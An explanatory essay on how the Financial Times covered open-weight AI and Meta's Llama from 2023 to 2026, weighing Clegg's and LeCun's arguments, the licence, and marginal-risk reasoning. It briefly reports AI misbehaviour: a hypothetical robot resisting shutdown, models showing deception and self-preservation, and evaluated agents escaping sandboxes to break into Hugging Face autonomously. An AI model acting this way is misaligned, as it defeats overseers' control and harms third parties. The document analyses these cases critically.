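# The Financial Times on open-weight AI models and Meta's Llama, 2023 to 2026

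## Nick Clegg's case for openness and the launch of Llama 2 in 2023

The Financial Times (FT) is a London daily newspaper that covers business, finance and politics. Since 2023 it has carried much of a public argument over whether the companies that build large AI models should let anyone download them. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is at the centre of the argument with Llama, a family of language models that it first released in February 2023. OpenAI and Google, its main rivals at the time, did not let the public download their best models. The FT's coverage mixes news reports with interviews, columns and opinion pieces by outsiders, some of whom work for the companies concerned.

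### What publishing the weights means

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, a word or part of a word at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very long list of numbers. The developer sets these in training by running a huge amount of text through the model and adjusting the numbers little by little so that the predictions improve. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta launched in July 2023, has 70 billion weights. *Llama 2*, Meta's own paper on the model (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), reports that the training text came to 2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and that training the whole family took 3.3 million hours of computing time on Nvidia's A100 chips. Copying the trained model is trivial by comparison, because 70 billion weights at two bytes each take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive.

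With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send questions and receive answers over the internet. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, ban an account or change the model overnight. Closed developers therefore guard the weights. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, no task took up more of the security chief's time than protecting the weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

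Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change how it behaves. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, a feature in Fortune, gives examples of the appeal. A law firm could train a specialised model and own the result, a health company could keep patient data under its own control, and researchers could examine the model's inner workings.

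People with worse aims have the same freedom. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a report from the US government's telecommunications agency, warns that wide availability of weights could let more people, including malicious ones, use a model's abilities and build more dangerous systems on top of them. Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests and put filters around it, but a downloader can leave out the filters and undo the refusals with more training. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think-tank Centre for Future Generations, says that making an open-weight model behave in ways its developer did not intend takes little expertise or money.

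A developer also cannot take back a release, because copies spread quickly and the developer cannot disable them. If someone finds a serious flaw later, the developer can publish a better version and urge people to switch, but the old file still works. However, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a 2026 newsletter article, points out that far fewer people can afford to run a leading model than can download one. This limit mattered less in 2023, when the smallest Llama 2 had 7 billion weights and a good gaming computer could run it.

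### The first Llama gets out

Meta had already found that weights are hard to contain. In November 2022 it released Galactica, a model trained on scientific text. Its researchers shut down the demo after three days of criticism because the model invented research papers and wrote about such things as the benefits of eating crushed glass. So when Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, it gave the model only to researchers who applied for access, with no commercial licence. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), described the purpose as speeding up research and helping others work on known faults such as toxic and biased output. It also reported that a version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times as large, which made Llama attractive well beyond universities.

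The full model leaked within a week, according to a BBC News report republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline; Goldman says "within weeks". It spread through 4chan, an anonymous message board, and online AI communities. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting the files, an effort its head of global affairs later likened to Swiss cheese. In June, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, criticising the release and warning of fraud, malware and harassment. Meanwhile, developers were asking Meta for more. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist and a supporter of open models, told Goldman that the demand surprised Meta's leaders and that they began holding weekly calls about whether to open the next version to everyone.

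### Clegg's argument in the FT

Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs and a former deputy prime minister of Britain, argued for openness in an opinion piece that the FT published in July 2023, shortly before Llama 2 came out. He wrote the piece as an outside contributor, and his company was about to act on the advice in it.

Clegg first argued that it was "not sustainable" to leave foundational technology with just a few large corporations, in a passage quoted in National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’*. He meant general models that other companies build their products on. Openness, he wrote, would give businesses, start-ups and researchers "access to tools they could never build themselves". A start-up that downloads Llama gets a finished model for free, and nobody can take it away. That is valuable, but the start-up does not get the means to train the next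 model. Touvron and colleagues say the cost of computing has confined development to a few players. Open release therefore spreads use of the technology much further than control over its direction, and the firm that pays for the training still decides whether there will be another release.

He then appealed to the record of open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. That record is good. Linux, an operating system built this way, runs much of the internet, and Facebook's founders built their site on open-source software. It is less clear how far the record carries over to AI models. A programmer can find and repair a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can read a model's 70 billion numbers that way, so finding out what it will do mostly means trying it. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons*, from the US cybersecurity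 agency CISA, partly accepts the comparison, saying that public study can help secure open models as it helped secure software. But its example of a developer who earns that confidence is one who trains a model in a publicly verifiable way or on public data. Meta published Llama 2's weights without its training data, which is one reason critics came to dispute the label "open source".

In the third step, on safety, Clegg wrote that people were mistaken to assume that releasing code or weights makes a system more vulnerable, because outside researchers can find problems much faster than a company's own teams. His example, which Social Media Today reproduces, was BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot. Researchers testing its second version found that they could trick it into remembering misinformation, and the third version resisted this better.

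The example only partly supports the argument. Outsiders found a fault and the developer corrected it in the next model, but anyone who kept the old model kept the fault. The example also concerns a system that other people might corrupt, whereas the main fear about open weights is that someone will use a sound system to harm third parties. Outside scrutiny helps with the first problem. It helps with the second only if it leads to a remedy that reaches the copies people already have, and Meta has no way to impose one after a release. Six months later, Meta's *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand* (2024), published on the company's own site, made a better case for scrutiny that does not depend on repairing faults. It argued that openness lets academics and journalists check what big companies claim about their models.

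Clegg's other proposals were less demanding of the industry. He wanted more stress-testing before release and more collaboration through the Partnership on AI, which Meta helped found. He also pointed to 22 "system cards" that Meta had published, but those explain how Facebook and Instagram rank and recommend posts, which has little to do with releasing a language model.

Earlier in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems, and some prominent researchers were warning of existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Clegg answered that such warnings assumed one or more technological leaps beyond the chatbots of the day. He said people were "still in the foothills debating the perils we might find at the mountaintop".

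He attached a condition to this that summaries of his position tend to omit. If such advances became more plausible, he wrote, they "may necessitate a different response", though there was time for the technology and its guardrails to develop. GPB's *Meta president of global affairs Nick Clegg expresses confidence* reports him saying that same year that if AI systems one day became extremely powerful, they should stay "under lock and key". Clegg was therefore defending the release of the models of 2023 while allowing that a later model might be too capable to publish. Meta later resorted to closed models, then turned to open ones again in the summer of 2026, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes. The move to closed models does not by itself contradict him. But Clegg did not specify in the passage which capability would change his answer, or who would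 judge when a model had reached it. That judgement has to be made before a model is released, because a release is permanent.

### The commercial case, and the licence

On 13 July the FT gave a different explanation of what Meta was doing, and reported, citing three people familiar with the project, that a commercial version of Llama was imminent. "The goal is to diminish the current dominance of OpenAI," said one source with knowledge of high-level strategy, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Meta plans to release its AI model for commercial use* (2023). The model would be free at first. Meta might later charge companies for fine-tuning it on their own data, but according to The Decoder's account of the story, the company had not decided whether to charge or for what. The Decoder added its own theory that unpaid outside developers would improve the model and Meta would profit from their work as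 if from an outsourced research department.

The story proved correct five days later, on 18 July, when Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use. It came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, each with a second version tuned for conversation. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported that Meta did not charge for the download, but that cloud companies sold the model as a paid hosted service, with Microsoft as "preferred" provider. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main backer. Meta's statement that day repeated Clegg's first point almost word for word, saying open models could benefit everyone and "not just a handful of big companies", though Axios pointed out that Meta is itself a big company.

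Llama 2's licence required any firm whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, quotes the clause and sums up the terms in its headline as open to everyone except really large rivals. Goldman also describes the clause as mainly a deterrent to Meta's Big Tech competitors.

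The licence's 700-million-user clause was narrower than most accounts suggest, because it counted users only as of Llama 2's release date. It covered the few companies that were already that large in June 2023, and a start-up that passed 700 million users later would not fall under it. OpenAI was almost certainly below the threshold too. Another term in the licence, which Meta posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, did more to restrain a company like OpenAI. It forbade anyone to use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model.

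The clause fits fairly well with the opinion piece's argument about concentration, at least on the surface. Denying the largest companies a free model while giving it to everyone else is one way to work against a market of two or three suppliers, and Fortune (2023) presented the clause alongside Clegg's article in that light. The same report quoted Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who thought that Meta wanted to become the default provider and that a capable free model would make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. Both accounts can be true. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving a model away costs it far less than it would cost a company that sells access to one. Zuckerberg made this point openly a year later.

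The licence fits the rest of Clegg's case less well. If scrutiny by many people makes models safer, there is no safety reason to make Google's engineers ask permission before using Llama. The ban on using Llama to improve other models also leaves some of the foundational technology with Meta. A commercial motive does not make Clegg's argument wrong, but it is a reason to expect the policy to last only as long as it serves Meta's interest. The FT's readers were given both the argument and the motive within the same month.

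### The exchange with Wendy Hall

Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at the University of Southampton who had co-chaired a review of AI for the British government, made the sharpest early objection on the BBC rather than in the FT. She worried about how to regulate open-source models and whether the industry could be trusted to police itself. "It's a bit like giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb," she said.

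Clegg replied on BBC radio's *Today* programme the day after the launch. He called the comparison "complete hyperbole", according to a news agency report carried in The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023). He said that warnings about AI that thinks for itself concerned systems that did not exist, and that the models Meta was releasing fell far short of them: "in many ways they're quite stupid". Llama 2 could not even generate images, he said, let alone build a biological weapon. He strongly agreed that AI needed regulation, and said that 350 people had spent several months stress-testing the models.

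Meta's own figures support Clegg on capability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4. On a programming test, they scored 29.9 and 67.0. Even GPT-4, the more capable model, was not building weapons by itself. Clegg's point about Llama 2's limits was still awkward for a product launch, and less than a fortnight earlier LeCun had told a conference in France that open platforms might be as good as closed ones within weeks.

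Touvron and colleagues also document the group of more than 350 employees, contractors and outside vendors, with experts in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and law, who tried to provoke the model into harmful answers. The developers then trained the model on the testers' findings. For the 7-billion-parameter version, successful attacks per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Touvron and colleagues call the findings from specific tests on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons "marginal" and say Meta mitigated them, but they give no further detail. All the testing targeted answers in English.

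Clegg went beyond the evidence when he told the BBC "without any fear of contradiction" that Llama 2 was safer than any other open-sourced language model. The Irish Times reported a broader claim, that it was safer than any language model on the internet. In Meta's tests, human raters judged answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts, and the tuned Llama 2 models did as well as or better than the competition overall. But according to Meta's paper, the content standards used in the tests probably favoured Llama. Falcon, another open model, violated those standards about as often as one of the Llama 2 versions, though its short answers were generally less helpful.

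The stress-testing has a larger limitation as a response to Hall's worry, because the safety scores describe only the conversational model as Meta shipped it. Meta also published the base models, which had not gone through the safety training. On a standard test of toxic language, the largest of these produced toxic text 24.6 per cent of the time, against 0.01 per cent for its tuned counterpart. A user who wanted a model without the safeguards therefore did not have to remove them. Hall had asked how anyone could regulate something once everybody had a copy. Clegg's answer, that Llama 2 was not very dangerous, was reasonable for July 2023, but it does not answer her question for any later model that is dangerous.

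Clegg's remaining defence was that the decision was out of Meta's hands. "Models are being open-sourced all the time already," he said, and companies were not at a T-junction where they could choose. But OpenAI and Google had chosen, and by Goldman's account Meta did too in the weeks before the launch. Some executives feared the legal consequences if somebody used the model for hacking, while LeCun and others pressed for release. Zuckerberg heard both sides, then said, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Meta still held back a version it had trained with 34 billion weights, citing "a lack of time to sufficiently red team".

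## Yann LeCun's October 2023 interview and his dismissal of existential risk

Clegg defended the release of Llama 2 by arguing that it was too weak to be dangerous. Three months later, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further. In an interview published on 19 October 2023, he told the Financial Times that it was "preposterous" to think AI might kill humanity, by design or by default. At the time, two FT journalists were preparing a series on superintelligence for Tech Tonic, the paper's technology podcast. LeCun planned to attend the AI safety summit that the British government was about to host at Bletchley Park.

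LeCun's opinion carried weight because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They won it for work on deep neural networks, the technology underlying language models. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio were calling for a slowdown and warning of existential risk. The podcast's first episode, the Financial Times' *Superintelligent AI* (2023), presented Bengio's concern alongside LeCun's dismissal of it. In June, Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023) had already quoted LeCun calling the threat "preposterously ridiculous".

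### Intelligence and the desire to dominate

LeCun blamed the fear on science fiction, particularly the *Terminator* films. "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," he said. He argued that if great intelligence made people want to rule, scientists like Albert Einstein would have ended up with wealth and power, but they had neither. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us* objected that Einstein was a worldwide celebrity, but fame isn't power, so Einstein's example still shows that a very intelligent being need not want to rule.

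LeCun's more careful opponents don't claim that intelligence must bring a desire to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the standard example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Suppose a robot's only task is to fetch coffee, and it has no ambition or fear of death. If it can plan, it can work out that it won't deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off, so preventing that becomes part of the task. Money, computing power and access to other machines are useful for almost any task in the same way. A more capable system will find more of these steps and carry them out better. The danger in Russell's example comes from giving a machine a harmless goal without adequate limits, which LeCun's example of Einstein doesn't address.

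Bengio also worries that language models, because they learn by imitating what people have written, may absorb human drives, including something like self-preservation. In a World Economic Forum podcast, the interviewer quoted a post in which Bengio listed deception, cheating, hacking and self-preservation among the behaviours of current models. If Bengio is right, LeCun can't assume that an intelligent machine will lack the urges that accompany intelligence in people.

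According to the summary in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun answers that AI systems will take their goals from humans, who will stay in charge. But Russell's robot also took its goal from a human, so LeCun needs to show that builders can set limits that AI systems will stay within.

### Cats, jets and what models can now do

LeCun also thought the argument was premature until there was a design that could rival a cat at learning. He said regulating leading AI models in 2023 would be like regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. He said the models of the day did not understand how the world works, could not plan and were "not capable of real reasoning". He thought OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been "consistently over-optimistic" and that human-level AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs.

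The claim about reasoning has not held up. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their result was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

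Some mathematicians and philosophers are unhappy with these results. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight, and that the machine-made ones don't. Their objection is about what people get from the proofs. The systems still found long chains of valid steps that nobody had found before, and it is hard to think of a sense of "real reasoning" that matters for safety and excludes this ability.

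LeCun has since narrowed the claim. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reported that he told an event in Seoul in October 2026 that language models excel where sequences are predictable, as in coding and mathematics. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported from the same event for the Korean site iNews24 that LeCun thought AI merely replayed the knowledge people had accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He had not made this exception in 2023, and it is a big one because breaking into computers is largely a software problem.

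LeCun's claims about the physical world are better supported. He said in Seoul that no robot can do what a 10-year-old does without any training, and that no car can yet drive itself everywhere without help, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. He explained the gap at a World Economic Forum debate while still at Meta. Text consists of words from a finite list, so a model can assign a probability to each possible next word. No such list exists for everything that might happen next in a video, and he called applying the same method there "completely intractable".

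His point about learning efficiency also stands. In 2023 he noted that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Llama 2 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show that a machine can learn from as little experience as a teenager or a cat.

But learning efficiency is a poor measure of danger. A model that needed an enormous amount of text to learn hacking can still break into a company's servers. Even if LeCun is right that machines learn badly, he may be wrong that the debate should wait until they learn well.

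The comparison with aviation helps LeCun less than it seems to. The United States passed its first major civil aviation law, the Air Commerce Act, in 1926, about 25 years before jet airliners carried paying passengers. The act regulated the pilots and aircraft of its day. Legislators could likewise have written rules for the models of 2023 without knowing what would follow them. Gizmodo complained that LeCun had overlooked the harms those models were already causing, such as bias and disinformation. He returned to the comparison in Seoul, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building a jet. Airliners became safe under binding rules and government inspection, so this version of the comparison is closer to an argument for regulation.

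He added in Seoul that AI improves gradually across many fields, so an all-powerful system can't appear overnight. That may well be true. Gradual progress gives people time to respond if they treat early failures as warnings.

### "Moral character" and the Hugging Face breach

LeCun did not deny that machines would become more intelligent than people in most domains, but he told the FT, "They will be under our control." He said builders could encode "moral character" in them, much as people enact laws to govern human behaviour. The comparison is odd because people break laws, which is why states also have police and courts. LeCun did not describe a method for encoding moral character in the interview.

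In July 2026, two advanced models that OpenAI was evaluating, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one it called "even more capable", broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, quotes the site's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part but found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". The incident gives some idea of how far developers still have to go. It also counts against LeCun's claim that models can't plan, because getting into another company's systems without human direction takes a series of steps towards a goal.

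LeCun had "zero concerns" about human extinction. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said in an interview with Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said such incidents were "totally preventable" and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed-off environments that should have contained the agents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible.

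LeCun's argument has some merit. A better sandbox might well have stopped the breach, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents sought power for its own sake, which fits his point about intelligence and domination. But if he is right that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, then following instructions led them into another company's computers. That is a milder version of the problem with Russell's coffee robot, so LeCun's explanation is not reassuring.

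LeCun's preferred safeguard also changed from the AI's own character in 2023 to barriers around it by 2026. Those barriers depend on the skill of the people who build them, and LeCun told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, he similarly attributed recent AI-related cyberattacks on South Korea's financial industry to companies that deployed agents without enough security expertise and had holes in their sandboxes.

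In the same report, LeCun concedes that users can prompt language models to break their safety rules, and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a model completely. 박 gives a more optimistic account, in which LeCun said that developers can fine-tune models not to give dangerous answers. Both accounts can be accurate if fine-tuning stops most bad answers but fails against a determined user, though that would still fall well short of giving a model moral character.

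LeCun's main hope is a different design, in which a system would have a goal, predict the result of each action it considered and check that result against safety limits before acting. He granted in Seoul that building this is not simple, but he considers it an engineering problem. The Hugging Face breach shows that companies have deployed capable agents before this safeguard exists, though it doesn't refute LeCun, who was talking about systems that nobody has yet built. Even a working version would depend on somebody having written limits that cover the situation and, with an open-weight model, on each person who downloads the model keeping the check in place.

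Bengio drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same breach. In a news agency interview published by The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he described autonomous action as the central threat, with agents that can get through security barriers and "enter any company". He spoke of the destruction of humanity as one possible extreme. LeCun can fairly say that one break-in during a test is very far from that, but it is much closer to the everyday loss of control that he had told the FT would not happen.

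### Who gains from regulation

LeCun's fourth argument was about the motives of the companies asking for rules. "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," he said, meaning that they wanted to shape regulation to their own advantage. He argued that early rules would entrench the largest technology companies and stifle competition, and that some of those companies had a "superiority complex" about being the only ones fit to develop AI safely. He compared the calls for control to early fears about the internet, which he said had flourished because it stayed open and decentralised.

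Later that month LeCun named the people he was criticizing. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but The Decoder lists Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, instead of Amodei. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war, according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023).

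The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that sells access to a closed model benefits if the law makes it harder for a rival to give one away. But Meta was that rival and stood to benefit just as plainly from light regulation, so if a commercial interest discredits Altman's warnings, it also discredits LeCun's reassurances. Gizmodo, in *Meta’s AI guy*, interpreted the interview as an attempt to persuade regulators not to act. A month earlier, in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) to the US Senate's intelligence committee, LeCun had introduced himself as both Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University.

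Hinton and Bengio are harder for LeCun to dismiss because neither was speaking for a company that sold AI. Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal, and Hinton was by then a former Google scientist, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*. The Decoder reports that LeCun replied that their "fear-mongering" gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists. Perhaps it did, but a warning can be useful to lobbyists and still be correct. Bengio acquired an interest of his own only after he had given his warnings. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI, received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments in September 2026.

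LeCun has since left Meta, as he discussed with the FT's Heikkilä in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, and he still dismisses the risk. He now chairs his own company, AMI Labs, though it is developing an alternative to language models and so has its own reasons to talk them down. Not all sceptics work in industry. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer who now works at a French public research institute, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview with Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. The charge of corporate interest doesn't fit some eminent scientists on both sides of the debate.

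LeCun seems less attached than he was in 2023 to the charge that safety was a guise. He told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", and that telling people AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes his own warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier charge.

### The May 2024 interview and the release of weights

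In a second FT interview in May 2024 (*Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*), LeCun explained the technical belief behind his confidence. He said that language models had a very limited grasp of logic, did not understand the physical world, lacked persistent memory, could not reason "in any reasonable definition of the term" and could not plan hierarchically, that is, break a large aim into smaller ones. He also called them "intrinsically unsafe" because they answer accurately only when trained on the right data.

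As a replacement, LeCun was pursuing what he called world modelling, which aims to give a machine common sense about how things behave. About 500 people at Fair, Meta's fundamental research lab, were working on it. In one line of work, they fed a system hours of video with frames missing and had it predict what came next, roughly as a child learns by watching. LeCun thought this approach could take 10 years to reach human-level intelligence. One former Meta employee called the effort "vague fluff", and a current one said that Fair had yet to prove itself a true rival to labs such as DeepMind.

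The interview came at an awkward time for Meta, which had lost nearly $200 billion in market value the month before, when Zuckerberg promised to spend more on AI. Meta had also just launched Llama 3, which Clegg and LeCun, two of its most prominent defenders of openness, described in nearly opposite terms in the same article. Clegg said the model had "vastly improved capabilities like reasoning", while LeCun called this kind of progress superficial and said the apparent reasoning was mostly "exploiting accumulated knowledge from lots of training data".

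LeCun's view removes much of the reason to fear that publishing a model's weights will prove to be an irreversible mistake, though the interview did not discuss releasing weights. Before a release, a developer has to worry about what the model might turn out to be able to do and what others might turn it into. If language models can never reason or plan like people, both are limited. Nobody could turn Llama into a system that escapes human control, however much computing power they added. A system that dangerous, if anyone ever builds one, would have a different design, and people could decide whether to publish it when it exists.

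It also means that a great deal depends on one forecast. By late 2026 models had passed LeCun's supposed limit on reasoning in mathematics, and he had conceded that they excel at mathematics and software. He can still argue that they will fail in the physical world, but by his own account he has misjudged language before. In *Learning Abstractions*, a 2026 conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, he recalled advocating self-supervised learning (in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own data) for many years without expecting it to succeed mainly in language. A developer who publishes weights because of a predicted limit on what models can do can't take them back if the prediction turns out to be too low.

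LeCun's forecast covers only what a model might do on its own. People can use a model to cause harm even if it would cause none by itself, and the FT's 2023 article noted that critics of open release feared disinformation, cyber warfare and bioterrorism.

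## How open Llama was, and whether releasing weights adds to misuse

How people can use a downloaded model, for good or harm, depends on what the developer releases. In 2024 the FT published three pieces that questioned whether Meta had released enough with Llama to call it open.

The first, "How 'open' is generative AI really? Not very", came out on 17 April. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has kept the standard definition of open-source software for more than 20 years, was drafting a definition for AI. In the passage the initiative reproduces on its website, the FT's writer predicted that technology companies would keep adding restrictions to models they called open.

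An FT columnist explained the problem more fully in August, in *We’re a long way from truly open-source AI*. Meta disclosed only Llama's weights, so users could adapt the model but couldn't see its training data and lacked the information to reproduce it from scratch. Critics called this "open washing" because companies benefited from the reputation of open-source software without meeting its terms. The columnist granted that the weights alone were useful to companies with sensitive data.

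The columnist also doubted that fully open AI would matter as much as Linux had. Linux was a clear alternative to Microsoft's Windows, and Microsoft's rivals IBM and Oracle backed it. The columnist expected many AI users to find a partly open model such as Llama adequate. That looks right so far, as developers have since moved in large numbers to Chinese models, most of which are also open-weight rather than fully open.

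The October piece, a news report, was the harshest of the three. Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's executive director, told the FT that Meta was "polluting" the term "open source". According to Mobile World Live, a trade news site, he called this "extremely damaging" at a time when the European Commission and other public bodies were supporting truly open technology. He said Google and Microsoft had stopped using the label for their models, but talks with Meta had not produced the same result. It's FOSS's *OSI Calls Out Meta for its Misleading 'Open Source' AI Models* also reports his worry that if companies could define the term to suit themselves, they could slip "their revenue-generating patents" into standards that public bodies meant to be open.

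Dario Gil, IBM's head of research, took a milder view in the same report. He complained that Meta's technical papers left too much out but still preferred Llama to "black box models".

The table compares Llama with a closed model and with Olmo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. In *Open source could pop the AI bubble*, an outside contribution to the Financial Times, the president of the Mozilla Foundation called Olmo "truly open" because its makers expose every step of development.

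| | Llama | Olmo | Closed model, such as GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Published | Secret |
| Training code | Secret | Published | Secret |
| Training data | General description only | Published | Secret |
| Licence limits | Largest companies need Meta's permission; Meta forbids some uses; some later versions exclude people in the EU | None on who may use it or for what | No copy to license; the developer sets terms of access and can withdraw it |

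### The Initiative's definition and Meta's reply

The Open Source Initiative published its definition of open-source AI on 28 October 2024, which requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system. According to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024), the developer must release the weights, the complete code for building and running the system, and detailed information about the training data. Llama did not meet the definition's requirements on code, data or licensing.

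The data rule was a compromise. A developer has to describe the data well enough for someone else to build an equivalent system, but doesn't have to publish the data itself. A stricter rule would exclude, for example, a medical model whose makers can't legally share patients' records. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) called the definition "terrible" because of this compromise. He argued that a neural network gets its behaviour from its training data, so the data is the source code.

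Meta rejected the definition for the opposite reason. A spokesperson said there was no single definition of open-source AI and earlier ones did not cover the complexity of current models. According to The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community*, the company objected to a yes-or-no test and preferred to treat openness as a spectrum. It also argued that the few models that met the Initiative's standard were not state of the art.

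Meta had a point that openness is a spectrum. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) also argues that openness has many parts and comes in degrees. But it warns against declaring a model open because of a single feature, and Meta was relying heavily on one, the weights. If openness is a spectrum, "open-weight" accurately describes Llama's place on it. The French developer Mistral was already using "open weights" for its Nemo model.

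The complexity of AI doesn't explain the licence's restrictions either. The Open Source Initiative points out in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the new AI definition isn't needed to show that Llama 3 isn't open source. The licence breaks the old rules for ordinary software by discriminating between users and restricting what they may do. Meta could have removed the clause on companies with more than 700 million users without revealing anything about its data.

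Meta said safety concerns prevented it from publishing Llama's training data. SiliconANGLE doubted that this was the only reason. Authors and publishers were suing Meta over copyright, and The New York Times had reported that the company acknowledged internally that the data included copyrighted work. A detailed description of the data might well have helped the plaintiffs.

### The three fears, and what marginal risk means

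Someone who wants to misuse Llama needs only the weights, which Meta has made available, and a licence won't stop a criminal. Full openness like Olmo's mainly helps researchers who want to know what a model learned and from where, so it probably adds little danger once the weights have been released.

In October 2023 the Financial Times cited critics who feared industrial-scale disinformation, cyber warfare and bioterrorism. The following month the founder of Sifted, a start-up news site that the FT backs, set out the dispute in a column for the paper. In the column, Geoffrey Hinton warned that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things". Supporters of open models ridiculed the idea that a model could tell people anything they couldn't get from the internet or a rogue scientist.

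Wendy Hall, who had compared releasing Llama 2 to handing out a template for a nuclear bomb, suggested a compromise in the same column. She wanted governments to treat AI models like cars, with strict safety standards for makers and prison for users who cause harm through irresponsible use. Prosecuting users is difficult with open weights, because the developer has no usage records to help the police. The columnist thought people would have to keep adjusting the balance between competition and control as models improved.

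Both camps were arguing about marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other open models. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into small companies' networks, and 20 succeed with the tools they already have. If 30 succeed after a developer publishes a new model, the marginal risk of the release is the 10 extra break-ins a year, because the other 20 would have happened without it.

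The answer also depends on what others have already released. If a rival's open model had already raised the yearly number of break-ins to 29, the new release would add only one. But if ten developers each release a model in turn, each slightly better than the last and each adding one break-in, the yearly total rises from 20 to 30, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own release made almost no difference.

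The severity of the misuse matters too. If a release raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 10,000 (also an invented figure), expected deaths would rise by 100 a year. A small marginal risk of bioterrorism may therefore be worse than a large marginal risk of fraud.

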